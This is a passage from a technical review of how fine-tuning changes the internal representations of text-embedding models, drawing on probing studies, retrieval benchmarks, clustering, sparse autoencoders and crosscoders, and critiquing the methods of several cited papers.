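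The table shows the change in accuracy at detecting swapped words, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, in SST-2 whether a film review is positive, and in RTE whether one text implies another.

| Fine-tuned on | Embedding | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Start marker | +4.73 | +5.35 | +3.39 |
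| CoLA | Mean | +1.45 | +1.74 | +0.66 |
| SST-2 | Start marker | −4.63 | −7.22 | −5.15 |
| SST-2 | Mean | −3.24 | −4.87 | −2.73 |
| SQuAD | Start marker | −1.50 | −4.33 | −3.46 |
| SQuAD | Mean | −1.66 | −3.09 | −3.11 |
| RTE | Start marker | −0.39 | +0.44 | −0.43 |
| RTE | Mean | −0.31 | −1.32 | −0.82 |

Grammatical acceptability depends on word order, so the gains from training on CoLA are unsurprising. But they mostly disappear with mean embeddings, and the fine-tuned start marker rarely beat the pretrained model's mean embedding by much. Mosbach and colleagues found that after CoLA training, RoBERTa's start marker spread its attention over more tokens in the last three layers. The start marker may therefore have gathered information that the other tokens already held.

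For sentiment, word order is closer to an unrelated concept, and the probes lost accuracy in all three models. Mosbach and colleagues warn that the models may not have forgotten word order, because the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe cannot separate. They don't report how much these figures vary between runs. They also attached BERT's and RoBERTa's original word-prediction heads to the fine-tuned encoders. Prediction got worse, more so after SST-2 than after CoLA, and the last layers accounted for most of the decline. But the original heads work like frozen probes, so here too the information may have moved rather than been lost.

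In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) found even larger differences between architectures. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, an autoregressive model, on six tasks, with three runs each, then used linear probes to read each word's part of speech, phrase type and semantic tag. BERT kept this information fully up to layer 9 on most tasks, but on MNLI the decline began between layers 5 and 7. In the other two models it began around layer 5, and accuracy eventually fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet. Even in these two models, the best layer's accuracy after fine-tuning was within 2% of the best layer's before, so the information was lost from the upper layers but not from the network as a whole.

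Durrani and colleagues also ranked the coordinates of the embeddings, which they call neurons, by how much each helped a part-of-speech probe. Before fine-tuning, even the least useful 5% of RoBERTa's neurons gave 95.3% accuracy. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the least useful 5% gave 60.4%, while the most useful 5% still gave 95.6%. Accuracy with the least useful 5% fell from 91.2% to 35.2% in XLNet, but only from 94.9% to 94.2% in BERT. Fine-tuning had thus removed many redundant copies of the part-of-speech information from RoBERTa and XLNet, but a probe with access to the right neurons would have lost little accuracy.

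The task also mattered. The upper layers kept more linguistic information after fine-tuning on RTE and two tasks on sentence similarity and paraphrase than after MNLI, SST-2 and a question-answering task. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks rely more on linguistic information. The amount of training could also explain the difference. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, SST-2 67,000 and MNLI over 390,000, so with identical settings the models probably received far more updates on the larger datasets.

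The settings Mosbach and colleagues used imply about 230 updates for RTE and 2,100 for SST-2, which fits RTE's smaller effect. But SQuAD involved about 8,200 updates and harmed the readout of word order less than SST-2 did, so the amount of training cannot fully explain the differences.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than their summaries suggest. All three groups found that BERT changed mainly in its upper layers, and the most severe losses occurred in models that Merchant and colleagues did not test. Much of the remaining difference arises because the groups measured different things.

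Merchant and Durrani probed the embeddings of individual words, while Mosbach probed embeddings of whole sentences. A classification loss acts directly on the start marker's embedding, so it pushes that embedding hardest to encode the target concept at the expense of others. The embeddings of individual words can keep information that no longer reaches the start marker, which is probably why information about word order was usually better preserved in the mean embedding.

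Some properties are also easier to preserve. A probe can often guess a word's part of speech from the word alone; for example, a probe on BERT's input layer scored 88.5. Detecting that two adjacent words have been swapped requires information about order and context, because the sentence still contains the same words. Fine-tuning could damage that information without much effect on a part-of-speech probe.

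The probes also differed. Merchant's edge probes were small neural networks, which can recover some information that is no longer linearly separable. A linear probe would miss that information, so the same change would appear as a loss. Both kinds of probe are valid, but the linear result matters more to someone who compares embeddings by cosine similarity or feeds them to a simple classifier. A loss confined to the last layer also matters a great deal to users of text-embedding models, because these models commonly take their output from that layer.

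### Readable but unused

A refitted probe can succeed even when the model does not use the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by training sentence encoders on versions of MNLI in which one property never varied. In one version, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the model choose a label. For comparison, they also trained encoders on equally large samples of ordinary MNLI.

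Probes recovered tense about equally well in both cases. For a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, probing accuracy was 82.8% when tense never varied and 82.9% when it did. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In another experiment, on the full dataset, replacing them with random embeddings lowered probing accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of network. These encoders predate transformers, but the result is directly relevant to bystander concepts because information from pretraining survived supervised training that did not require it.

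However, this was a favourable case. In Masip and colleagues' model with a bias term, training does not move the vector of a property that never varies, but it can still move the vector of a bystander concept that varies within the labelled classes.

The same gap complicates the findings on BERT. Merchant and colleagues could still read syntax from fine-tuned models with probes, but they cite earlier evidence that such models often ignore syntax and rely on shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared syntax probes with grammatical judgements in 32 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, and reported that probe results did not explain how well the models performed.

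Above-chance probe accuracy does not prove that knowledge is left over either. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a linear probe recovered an image class 45% of the time from a network retrained without that class, compared with 98% for the original network, which had trained on it. The retrained network had presumably learned features from other classes that also helped to identify the missing one. A study of lost concepts therefore needs a reference model that never learned the concept, as well as a random one.

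Whether a model uses a concept can also depend on the task. The models that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned rarely produced the dropped grammar rules, but when those rules appeared in the context, the models still used them to predict what came next, until the embeddings began to drift. The time to suppress the output scaled with the inverse of the learning rate, while the time until the drift scaled with its inverse square. Luo and colleagues report a similar gap in a model they pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

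### Evidence from newer models

Probing studies of larger language models mostly suggest that fine-tuning leaves other concepts readable, but few test this directly. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) probed two Llama models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, before and after converting them into text-embedding models. They first let each token attend to later ones and trained the models to fill in masked words, then applied contrastive training in supervised and unsupervised versions. The training did not target any of the probed properties, such as whether a noun is animate or a verb describes a completed action.

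The masked-word stage made most properties harder to read out. Contrastive training generally reversed this and often raised accuracy above that of the original model. The exceptions were human ratings of how concrete a word is and how strongly it relates to each of the senses, where supervised contrastive training did not consistently improve on the original. Supervised contrastive training also produced the highest average cosine similarity between random words, but those models generally did best on the probes, so higher similarity did not indicate lost information.

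*Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from probing sentiment classifiers for grammatical relations such as subject and negation. Adding contrastive losses raised accuracy on each context-dependent relation by 24 to 91 points, to above 90%, so the ordinary sentiment classifier must have scored below 10% on at least one of them. The study attributes part of the problem in one variant to sentiment training erasing pretrained syntax. But the comparison doesn't include an encoder from before sentiment training, so the size of any loss is unknown.

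In Duan's tests on chat models, refitting the probes recovered nearly all of the accuracy that the frozen probes had lost, which agrees better with the older findings on BERT. The claim that losses are small at every layer has less support, because results from RoBERTa and XLNet contradicted it in 2021. Feng and colleagues probed only the last layer of models from 2023, and the conversion changed the attention pattern along with the training objective, so their results cannot answer the question for current embedding models.

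## Retrieval tests: whether geometric change predicts lost performance

Probing requires labels for every concept, and teams that fine-tune an embedding model for search often have none for the material they did not train on. They can still run the same unlabelled texts through the original and fine-tuned models and measure how much the geometry has changed. This measurement would be a useful warning if a large change reliably meant worse performance. Retrieval benchmarks record which passages answer which queries, so they can be used to test whether it does.

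A retrieval test embeds queries and passages with the same model, ranks the passages by similarity to each query, and scores the top of the ranking. If the only relevant passage is at rank r within the top ten, the query scores 1/r on MRR@10 and 1/log₂(r + 1) on nDCG@10. At rank two, for example, the scores are 0.5 and 0.63. Both are zero if the passage is outside the top ten. Rotating the whole space does not change the ranking. But retrieval can get worse when a concept's signal shrinks relative to everything else, even if a refitted probe would still detect the concept, because retrieval has no trained classifier to compensate for the change.

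### Two measures of overall change

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of embeddings. If X and Y hold the two models' centred embeddings, as in Procrustes alignment, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the cosine between the two models' tables of dot products for all pairs of inputs. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating either space or rescaling it uniformly leaves it unchanged.

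Neighbour overlap looks at local structure. For each of n inputs, find the k nearest neighbours in the base model, Nₖ(i), and in the fine-tuned model, Nₖ′(i). The overlap is the average share of neighbours that stay the same:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ Nₖ′(i)| / k.

Randomly shuffled embeddings would score about k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

For example, suppose there are four reviews, one favourable and one unfavourable for each of a hotel and a restaurant. Topic is at ±2 on axis 1 and sentiment is at ±1 on axis 2. Each review's nearest neighbour is the other review of the same business, and its second nearest is the other business's review with the same sentiment.

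| Change | CKA | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 2 | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment stretches to ±3 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Sentiment shrinks to ±0.01 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | Nearly all of sentiment |

Stretching the sentiment axis replaces every nearest neighbour, although topic can still be decoded as well as before. Shrinking the axis changes no neighbours, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would then reduce a sentiment probe's accuracy to 54%. Both measures mostly reflect the dominant directions, as do other comparisons of whole embeddings.

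### Similar drift with different losses

Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, tested whether real models behave this way. He started from E5-base-v2, a text encoder whose developers had already trained it contrastively for search, and altered it in several ways:

- Contrastive fine-tuning on queries and passages from MS MARCO, a web-search dataset, using LoRA.
- The same training with all weights free to change.
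- Masked-word training, in which the model fills in hidden words, on the same MS MARCO passages.
- Masked-word training on 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs.
- Random noise in every weight, with a standard deviation of 16% of the weight's size.
- Random low-rank changes, scaled in each layer to the size of the changes that contrastive LoRA had made.

He measured overlap at k = 10 and CKA on a fixed set of MS MARCO queries. He also measured nDCG@10 on MS MARCO and on NFCorpus, a medical search benchmark. The last two columns give the change in nDCG@10 in percentage points. The results for each trained model are averages over three runs.

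| Change to E5 | Neighbour overlap | CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random low-rank | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive, LoRA | 0.597 | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise | 0.570 | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive, all weights | 0.569 | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia | 0.479 | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, MS MARCO | 0.434 | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

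Contrastive fine-tuning replaced about 40% of each query's neighbours, yet both retrieval scores stayed within the base model's 95% interval. Masked-word training on the same passages replaced 57% and lowered both scores by more than 10 points. Only the loss function changed, so the corpus cannot explain this difference. Tonmoy had registered the comparison in advance, specifying that a drop of at least 5 points on MS MARCO would indicate that the loss function was responsible.

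The random low-rank changes were as large as those from contrastive LoRA but left 97% of neighbours in place, so the size of a weight change was a poor guide even to how far the embeddings moved. Training all the weights gave almost the same result as LoRA, so LoRA's restriction to a few directions does not explain why retrieval was preserved.

Geometric drift was only loosely matched, although the abstract describes it as held fixed. In the table, more drift nearly always goes with a larger loss on MS MARCO. The results therefore fit another explanation, in which retrieval changes little until overlap falls to about 0.57 and deteriorates quickly below that. Tonmoy's defence is that across four of the conditions the MS MARCO loss varied 7.85-fold while the share of replaced neighbours varied only 1.4-fold. The 7.85-fold figure depends heavily on the 1.3-point loss under random noise, the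 smallest and least certain of the four. The loss varied about fivefold between contrastive LoRA and masked-word training on MS MARCO.

Random noise and contrastive training of all weights produced the closest overlaps, 0.570 and 0.569, but the noise lowered the score on the medical benchmark, NFCorpus, by 5 points more. The two models remained close when Tonmoy measured overlap on medical passages instead (0.674 and 0.679), so checking the geometry of the affected text would not have revealed the difference. Part of the 5-point gap could be chance, because NFCorpus scores are noisy. Random low-rank changes raised the score by 3.4 points even though they barely altered the geometry.

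The small losses on medical queries after contrastive training are encouraging for unrelated concepts, since those queries were outside the training data. However, the fine-tuning run was atypical because it didn't improve retrieval on its target, MS MARCO, perhaps because E5 was already good at it. The study is also a single-author preprint that nobody appears to have replicated.

### When more drift comes with better retrieval

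Tonmoy's results for BERT are harder to explain by a threshold, because the model that drifted much further performed better. He repeated the masked-word and contrastive training on BERT, which was originally trained on masked words and was a poor search model. Masked-word training left an overlap of 0.836 and raised the NFCorpus score by 1.2 points, from 7.0% to 8.1%. Contrastive training reduced the overlap to 0.321 and raised the score by 16 points, to 22.9%.

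Tonmoy explains both sets of results by how closely the new loss matches the pretraining loss, which determines how far the geometry moves, and how closely it matches the test, which determines whether performance improves. BERT had little left to learn from predicting masked words, so its embeddings hardly moved. E5 had to undo some of its contrastive training to predict masked words well.

This account is plausible, but the BERT experiment could not test it at equal drift. Tonmoy had planned to compare the two BERT models at an overlap between 0.28 and 0.36, but the masked-word model ended far outside that range. BERT also started with almost no retrieval performance. The experiment shows that large drift can accompany a large gain, but it gives little evidence about whether an existing ability would survive such drift.

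### Badly fitted probes

Labelled tests can also mislead. Tonmoy trained linear probes on E5 embeddings to sort customers' banking questions into 77 categories. Accuracy was 63.5% with 2,000 training examples and a fixed regularisation constant, which controls the penalty on large weights. It rose to 92.05% with 10,000 examples and a constant chosen by cross-validation. The embeddings were identical, so the 28.5-point gap came entirely from how he fitted the probes.

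Using the same weak probe before and after fine-tuning still gave misleading results. Its accuracy rose from 63.5% to about 78% during contrastive training, while the stronger probe's stayed at about 93%. A researcher with only the weak probe would have reported a 14.6-point gain in a bystander concept that was almost fully readable throughout. One possible cause is the probe's fixed penalty on large weights. A classifier needs large weights to separate embeddings that lie close together, but smaller weights are enough once the embeddings spread out, as they often do during contrastive training.

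Tonmoy produced the gap by changing the number of examples and the regularisation together, on a task with many categories and only about 26 examples of each for the weak probe. Probes for two or three labels should be less sensitive, so the gap does not support his suggestion that every probing result under 28.5 points is noise. But small reported losses, such as those in BERT's linguistic properties, are convincing only if the probes had enough data and well-chosen regularisation in both models.

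### Gains and losses from specialised training

*ChEmbed* is a more typical case, in which fine-tuning clearly improved the target. It trained a general text-embedding model on 1.7 million query-passage pairs, almost all about chemistry. This spread the embeddings out, as the section on geometry described. The average cosine similarity between passages fell further for chemistry papers than for encyclopedia text, which in this test was also about chemistry.

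Neighbour overlap at k = 10 was 35.4% for the papers and 42.7% for the encyclopedia passages. At k = 50 the figures were nearly equal, at 44.0% and 43.9%. Both measures would have suggested a problem for both kinds of text, and a worse one for the papers. The table shows how performance changed. V-measure scores how well clusters match known labels, and the figures for encyclopedic and general retrieval are averages over several tasks.

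| Test | Score | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, chemistry papers | MRR@10 | 0.781 | 0.879 |
| Retrieval, encyclopedic chemistry | MRR@10 | 0.728 | 0.672 |
| Retrieval, general | nDCG@10 | 0.544 | 0.467 |
| Classification, chemistry | Accuracy | 0.838 | 0.807 |
| Classification, general | Accuracy | 0.684 | 0.698 |
| Clustering, chemistry | V-measure | 0.607 | 0.508 |
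| Clustering, general | V-measure | 0.458 | 0.434 |

Retrieval improved for the text whose neighbourhoods had changed more at k = 10 and apparently worsened for the encyclopedic text. The encyclopedic result is weak evidence because its two tasks have only 27 and 18 queries and neither drop is statistically significant. The 7.7-point drop in general retrieval is more credible because it covers ten tasks with an average of 1,482 queries each, but *ChEmbed* does not report overlap or cosines for the texts in those tasks. *ChEmbed* also cautions that the geometric changes may not have caused the differences in retrieval.

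Scores on general classification tests rose slightly, while scores on general retrieval tests fell. The classification tests train a new classifier on each model's embeddings, as a refitted probe does, so the classifier could still recover the information it needed. The classification and retrieval tests use different datasets, but the pattern is consistent with a model that kept general information while its similarity scores came to reflect other things.

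The largest loss outside retrieval was in clustering chemistry texts, even though chemistry was the subject of the training. Whether fine-tuning hurts performance can therefore depend as much on the task as on the subject. Testing only subjects other than chemistry would have missed this loss.

Averages can also hide opposite effects within a single benchmark. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, fine-tuned a sentence encoder on synonyms and dictionary definitions. Anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to crowd together in one direction, fell from 0.126 to 0.012. The share of terms whose definition appeared in the top ten results rose from 0.552 to 0.654. The original encoder tended to rate negated definitions as more similar to a term than correct ones (AUC 0.470), while the fine-tuned encoder almost always rated the correct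 ones higher (AUC 0.980).

The effect on noun phrases depended on how the adjective modifies the noun. Training helped with phrases such as "wooden table", which describes something that is both wooden and a table. It harmed relational phrases, such as "marine biologist", and phrases such as "alleged thief" or "fake gun", which may not describe a thief or a gun. Mohr and colleagues attribute this to training pairs that reward equivalent meaning regardless of phrase type. They ran each condition only once, but a single anisotropy figure could not have been used to predict which phrases training would harm.

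### Correlations across datasets

If geometric change predicts performance, the two should correlate across many training runs. Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*. They needed one because they were adapting a Finnish version of BERT to unlabeled pathology reports and could not measure whether the adaptation helped, so they repeated the masked-word training on public Finnish datasets and tested classifiers on the nine labeled versions.

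Classification tended to improve more when the embeddings became more evenly spread and when the early layers changed more. Change in the later layers, where most studies of fine-tuning find the largest effects, did not correlate strongly with improvement. The amount of change also didn't follow the training loss. On one set of legal texts, the loss fell sharply but the embeddings changed the least.

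Luisto and colleagues stress that these correlations are only suggestions for further research. They compared 91 features of the training with 129 measures of improvement, nearly 12,000 combinations, without correcting for the number of tests. With nine data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to reach the usual 5% threshold, and hundreds of unrelated combinations could do so by chance. Several of the nine are also samples of different sizes from the same source.

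The study provides even less evidence about lost concepts. Each classifier worked on the kind of text that the model had just trained on, and its average score rose on all nine datasets. Because the data contain no losses, the correlations cannot show whether geometric change predicts them. The training also used masked words rather than labels.

### How long a low score lasts

A model can perform badly with its current geometry and still be a good starting point for more training. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) trained nine language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to predict any of several synonyms instead of one exact word. For comparison, they trained other versions on ordinary next-word prediction and on deliberately corrupted synonym sets. They scored the embeddings on human judgements of sentence similarity and on 15 other tasks, such as classification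 and clustering.

Versions of the same model differed by up to 30 points. This largest gap was in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, which scored 48.2 on sentence similarity after synonym training and 18.2 after training on corrupted sets. Zhang and colleagues then gave every version the same contrastive fine-tuning on 50,000 sentence triplets, after which the two Qwen versions scored 79.9 and 80.1. Across all models and tasks, the remaining differences were at most 1.16 points for versions trained on one corpus and 1.73 for those trained on the other.

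The corrupted training thus made the embeddings much worse for direct use but did no lasting harm to these tasks. As with the fine-tuned ImageNet networks of Kornblith and colleagues, the scores are not enough to tell whether the information survived or was relearned. The first round of training was also short, at about 2 million tokens per pass through the data, so longer training might have done damage harder to reverse. Zhang and colleagues report neither CKA nor neighbour overlap, and left out retrieval over long texts.

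### What a geometric alarm justifies

Low neighbourhood overlap or low CKA is good evidence that the relations between embeddings have changed by more than a rotation, which is a reason to run labelled tests before replacing a model. BERT's retrieval improved most when its neighbourhoods changed most, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model has lost a concept.

High values do not rule out lost performance either. The two measures can stay near 1 when a minor concept disappears, as in the example of the four reviews. They also equal 1 after a pure rotation, which can stop frozen probes from working and make new queries incompatible with a stored index of old embeddings.

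The amount of drift measured depends strongly on the test data. When Tonmoy fine-tuned the image-text model CLIP, neighbour overlap for the same checkpoint fell by 67% on images from the training data and by 29% on general images. A fixed threshold for "too much drift" therefore makes little sense across studies. The measures may be more useful within one team, because Tonmoy reports that they track the size of the effect as long as the base model's objective, the new objective and the kind of test stay the same. A team that has run labelled tests on earlier versions could use drift on the same texts to decide which new version to examine first.

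The labelled test does not need to be large. If a query's MRR typically changes by 0.3 between two models, a test with 150 queries has a standard error of about 0.024, small enough to detect an average loss of 0.05. With 27 queries, the standard error is 0.058, too large to distinguish the same loss from chance.

It is harder to make retrieval tests cover every concept that fine-tuning might change than to make them precise. *ChEmbed* compares a version trained with the original vocabulary to one trained with added chemical terms and a different schedule. The two were almost equal at retrieving chemistry papers, with MRR@10 of 0.879 and 0.882, but their average precision at finding compounds by chemical role was 0.203 and 0.315. A test on papers alone would have missed this difference, and any set of labelled tests will miss changes in concepts it doesn't include.

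## Unlabelled features: counting concepts gained and lost

Researchers can look for changes in unlabelled concepts by using an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the embeddings of the base and fine-tuned models, then counting the patterns that appear in only one model. But the count depends on how the algorithm defines a pattern and on the criterion for treating two patterns as the same.

### Clusters of words

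Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, looked for concepts by clustering the embeddings of individual words. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa on film-review sentiment (SST-2), on inference between sentences (MNLI) and on hate-speech detection. Then they passed the training texts through the original and fine-tuned versions of each model and clustered the embeddings at every layer.

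The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, and stops when 600 remain. One of BERT's clusters contained nouns ending in "y", and another contained names connected with television.

A cluster matches another if at least 95% of its words also belong to the other. The rule is strict because a cluster of 20 words does not match if two of them are missing from the other cluster. It is also one-sided, because a cluster of ten words matches any larger cluster that contains all ten. A narrow concept that merges into a broad one can therefore still count as preserved.

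After sentiment training, 52% of the clusters in BERT's input layer had a match in the original model, compared with 46% in XLM-RoBERTa and 38% in ALBERT. The share fell with depth and was close to zero near the output. ALBERT kept matches only in its first two or three layers. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to ALBERT's shared weights, which prevent it from adapting its upper layers without also changing the lower ones.

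Only about half of the clusters in BERT's input layer matched, which is surprising because Merchant and colleagues found that BERT's early layers change little in fine-tuning for classification. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from unstable clustering. The clustering study has no noise floor, such as the match rate between two samples of text from the same model.

The researchers also compared the clusters with categories from linguistics. The table shows the percentage of clusters across all layers that matched a category before and after sentiment training. Semantic tags mark meanings such as negation or the months of the year, and supertags describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

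| Model | Semantic tags | Phrase types | Supertags |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.5 → 17.0 | 27.3 → 21.4 | 20.6 → 15.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 22.6 → 18.0 | 22.1 → 19.9 | 17.9 → 15.2 |
| ALBERT | 27.3 → 5.3 | 32.6 → 8.2 | 25.6 → 4.1 |

For semantic tags, BERT lost 28% of its matches, XLM-RoBERTa 20% and ALBERT 81%. The losses were greatest in the upper layers. In BERT's final layers, fewer than 5% of clusters still matched a part of speech after sentiment training. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech instead, this share rose from at most 23% in the original model to above 80%.

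The sentiment models also gained many clusters in their last layers that consisted of words found only in positive reviews or only in negative ones. Neither the original models nor the models fine-tuned on MNLI had such clusters. To see whether the new clusters affected predictions, Durrani and colleagues put words from them in front of test sentences. Words from the five most effective clusters for each class reversed 41 to 45% of BERT's sentiment predictions and 69 to 77% of ALBERT's. The researchers did not try words from other clusters for comparison.

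A cluster can disappear without any loss of information. Suppose nouns and verbs lie at +1 and −1 on axis 1, and positive and negative words at +0.5 and −0.5 on axis 2. An algorithm that makes two clusters will separate nouns from verbs. If fine-tuning stretches axis 2 to ±2, the algorithm will instead separate positive words from negative ones, and neither cluster will match a part of speech. A probe could still predict the part of speech perfectly from axis 1. Because the number of clusters is fixed, fewer clusters match other concepts as the target concept spreads out. This may be why losses appear larger in the clusters than in the same group's 2021 probing results, where probes could still predict parts of speech from most of BERT's layers.

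### Reading a fine-tuned model with the base model's dictionary

Clustering puts each word occurrence in a single group, although a word can be a noun, a plural and an insult at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows several features to be active together. It turns an embedding h into a code z, then reconstructs the embedding from the code:

z = σ(Wh + b),  ĥ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + c.

Each dictionary entry j has a direction dⱼ and an activation zⱼ. The function σ sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most activations at zero. The dictionary is usually many times larger than the embedding, to allow for superposition.

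Two models that each have their own dictionary are hard to compare because the order of the entries is arbitrary, and even two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds learn partly different features. Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, trained separate SAEs on BERT before and after fine-tuning and compared entries with the same index. Entry 12 in one dictionary need not correspond to entry 12 in the other, so this comparison provides little evidence of how any concept changed.

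*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) avoided the problem by using one fixed dictionary for both models. Chopra started with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model with 1,152-dimensional embeddings, and used SAEs that Google had already trained on it. He then fine-tuned the model separately on each of four tasks, updating all its weights: sentence inference (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), responses to harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calls to software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50.

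The table shows the average cosine similarity between old and new embeddings of the same tokens, and between their sparse codes. The codes come from the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 entries. All values are from the end of training.

| Task | Layer 7, embedding | Layer 7, sparse code | Layer 22, embedding | Layer 22, sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
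| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The study's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for the sparse codes on MultiNLI at layer 22. By either figure, the codes changed far more than the embeddings. Chopra concludes that stable embeddings hide a substantial change in the underlying features.

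A high cosine between embeddings can hide such a change, because it mostly reflects the dominant directions. Chopra did not subtract the mean embedding, so a large component shared by all tokens could have kept the cosines high.

But the cosine between sparse codes can also be low when the underlying change is small. Suppose four dictionary entries have a threshold of 1, and their values before thresholding are 1.05, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.95. The code is (1.05, 1.05, 0, 0). If fine-tuning lowers the first two values by 0.1 and raises the other two by 0.1, the code becomes (0, 0, 1.05, 1.05). The cosine between the codes is then 0, although the cosine between the values before thresholding is 0.995.

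One could measure how much of the drop comes from thresholds by adding random noise to the base embeddings until their cosine with the originals fell to 0.960, then checking how far the sparse cosine fell. Chopra does not report this control. The fixed dictionary also works like a large set of frozen probes, so it can miss a feature that has merely rotated.

### Which features flip

Chopra also tried to identify the affected features. His test has four steps:

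1. Subtract each token's base embedding from its fine-tuned embedding, and find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.
2. Move 500 base embeddings by one standard deviation along each direction.
3. Count how many dictionary entries flip, meaning that they switch from active to inactive or the reverse.
4. For each direction that causes unusually many flips, take the ten entries that flip most often.

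He looked up automatically generated descriptions of these entries, and a language model sorted them into seven categories, such as code, reasoning and safety. The last category, "collateral", was for features unrelated to any assistant skill, such as trivia about particular people or places. The table shows how many entries fell into this category, again for the largest dictionary.

| Task | Collateral at layer 7 | Collateral at layer 22 |
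|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GSM8K | 5 of 10 | 3 of 20 |
| WildJailbreak | 6 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| Tool calling | 4 of 10 | 6 of 50 |

In total, 30 of the 150 entries (20%) were collateral. The shares for individual tasks are very uncertain. For example, five out of ten has a 95% interval from about 19% to 81%, even if the ten entries are independent. The collateral share also depends on the size of the dictionary. For tool calling at layer 22, it was 42.5% with 16,384 entries and 12% with 262,144. Chopra suggests that small dictionaries combine unrelated concepts in a single entry.

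Counting flips ignores the size of a change. With a threshold of 1, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 counts as a flip, but a fall from 3 to 1.1 does not, although the entry has lost almost two-thirds of its activation. The test may therefore select entries that were barely active to begin with.

The larger problem is that Chopra compared the directions of change only with one another, not with random directions of the same length, which might flip just as many collateral entries. Such a baseline would also help to interpret his finding that code features made up 40% of the flipped entries for MultiNLI and 25% for GSM8K at layer 22, although neither task involves programming. If code features make up a similar share of the entries that flip easily, fine-tuning may not have affected code in particular.

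His conclusion that safety training mainly disrupts early layers is also doubtful. It relies on WildJailbreak having 30 flipped entries at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. Each selected direction contributes exactly 10 entries, so the counts differ only because he selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The sparse codes for WildJailbreak changed much more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

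### Crosscoders and features that only look new

Crosscoders, which Masip and colleagues used to track features from task to task, avoid the need for a fixed dictionary by training on both models together. For each input, a crosscoder computes a single code with activations fⱼ, then reconstructs both embeddings from it. Each feature has one direction for the base model, dⱼᵇ, and another for the fine-tuned model, dⱼᶠ. Their relative lengths indicate where the feature exists:

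Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼᶠ‖ − ‖dⱼᵇ‖) / max(‖dⱼᶠ‖, ‖dⱼᵇ‖)].

A Δ of 0 means only the base model uses the feature, which suggests that fine-tuning removed it. A Δ of 1 means only the fine-tuned model uses it, and 0.5 means the feature's direction is equally long in both models. If the direction has a length of 0.5 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model, Δ is 0.75.

Crosscoders thus seem to count the features gained and lost directly. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the original 2024 version often classified shared features as new. That version encouraged sparsity with an L1 penalty, equal to fⱼ(‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᶠ‖) for each feature, which creates two kinds of error.

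One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a short vector to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 0.3 to the base model's embedding and 1 to the fine-tuned model's, and its activation is 1. For a contribution a and a vector of length r, the crosscoder minimises (a − r)² + λr. The best length is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the feature's vector has length 0.7 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model. Δ is then 1, so the feature looks new even though fine-tuning only strengthened it.

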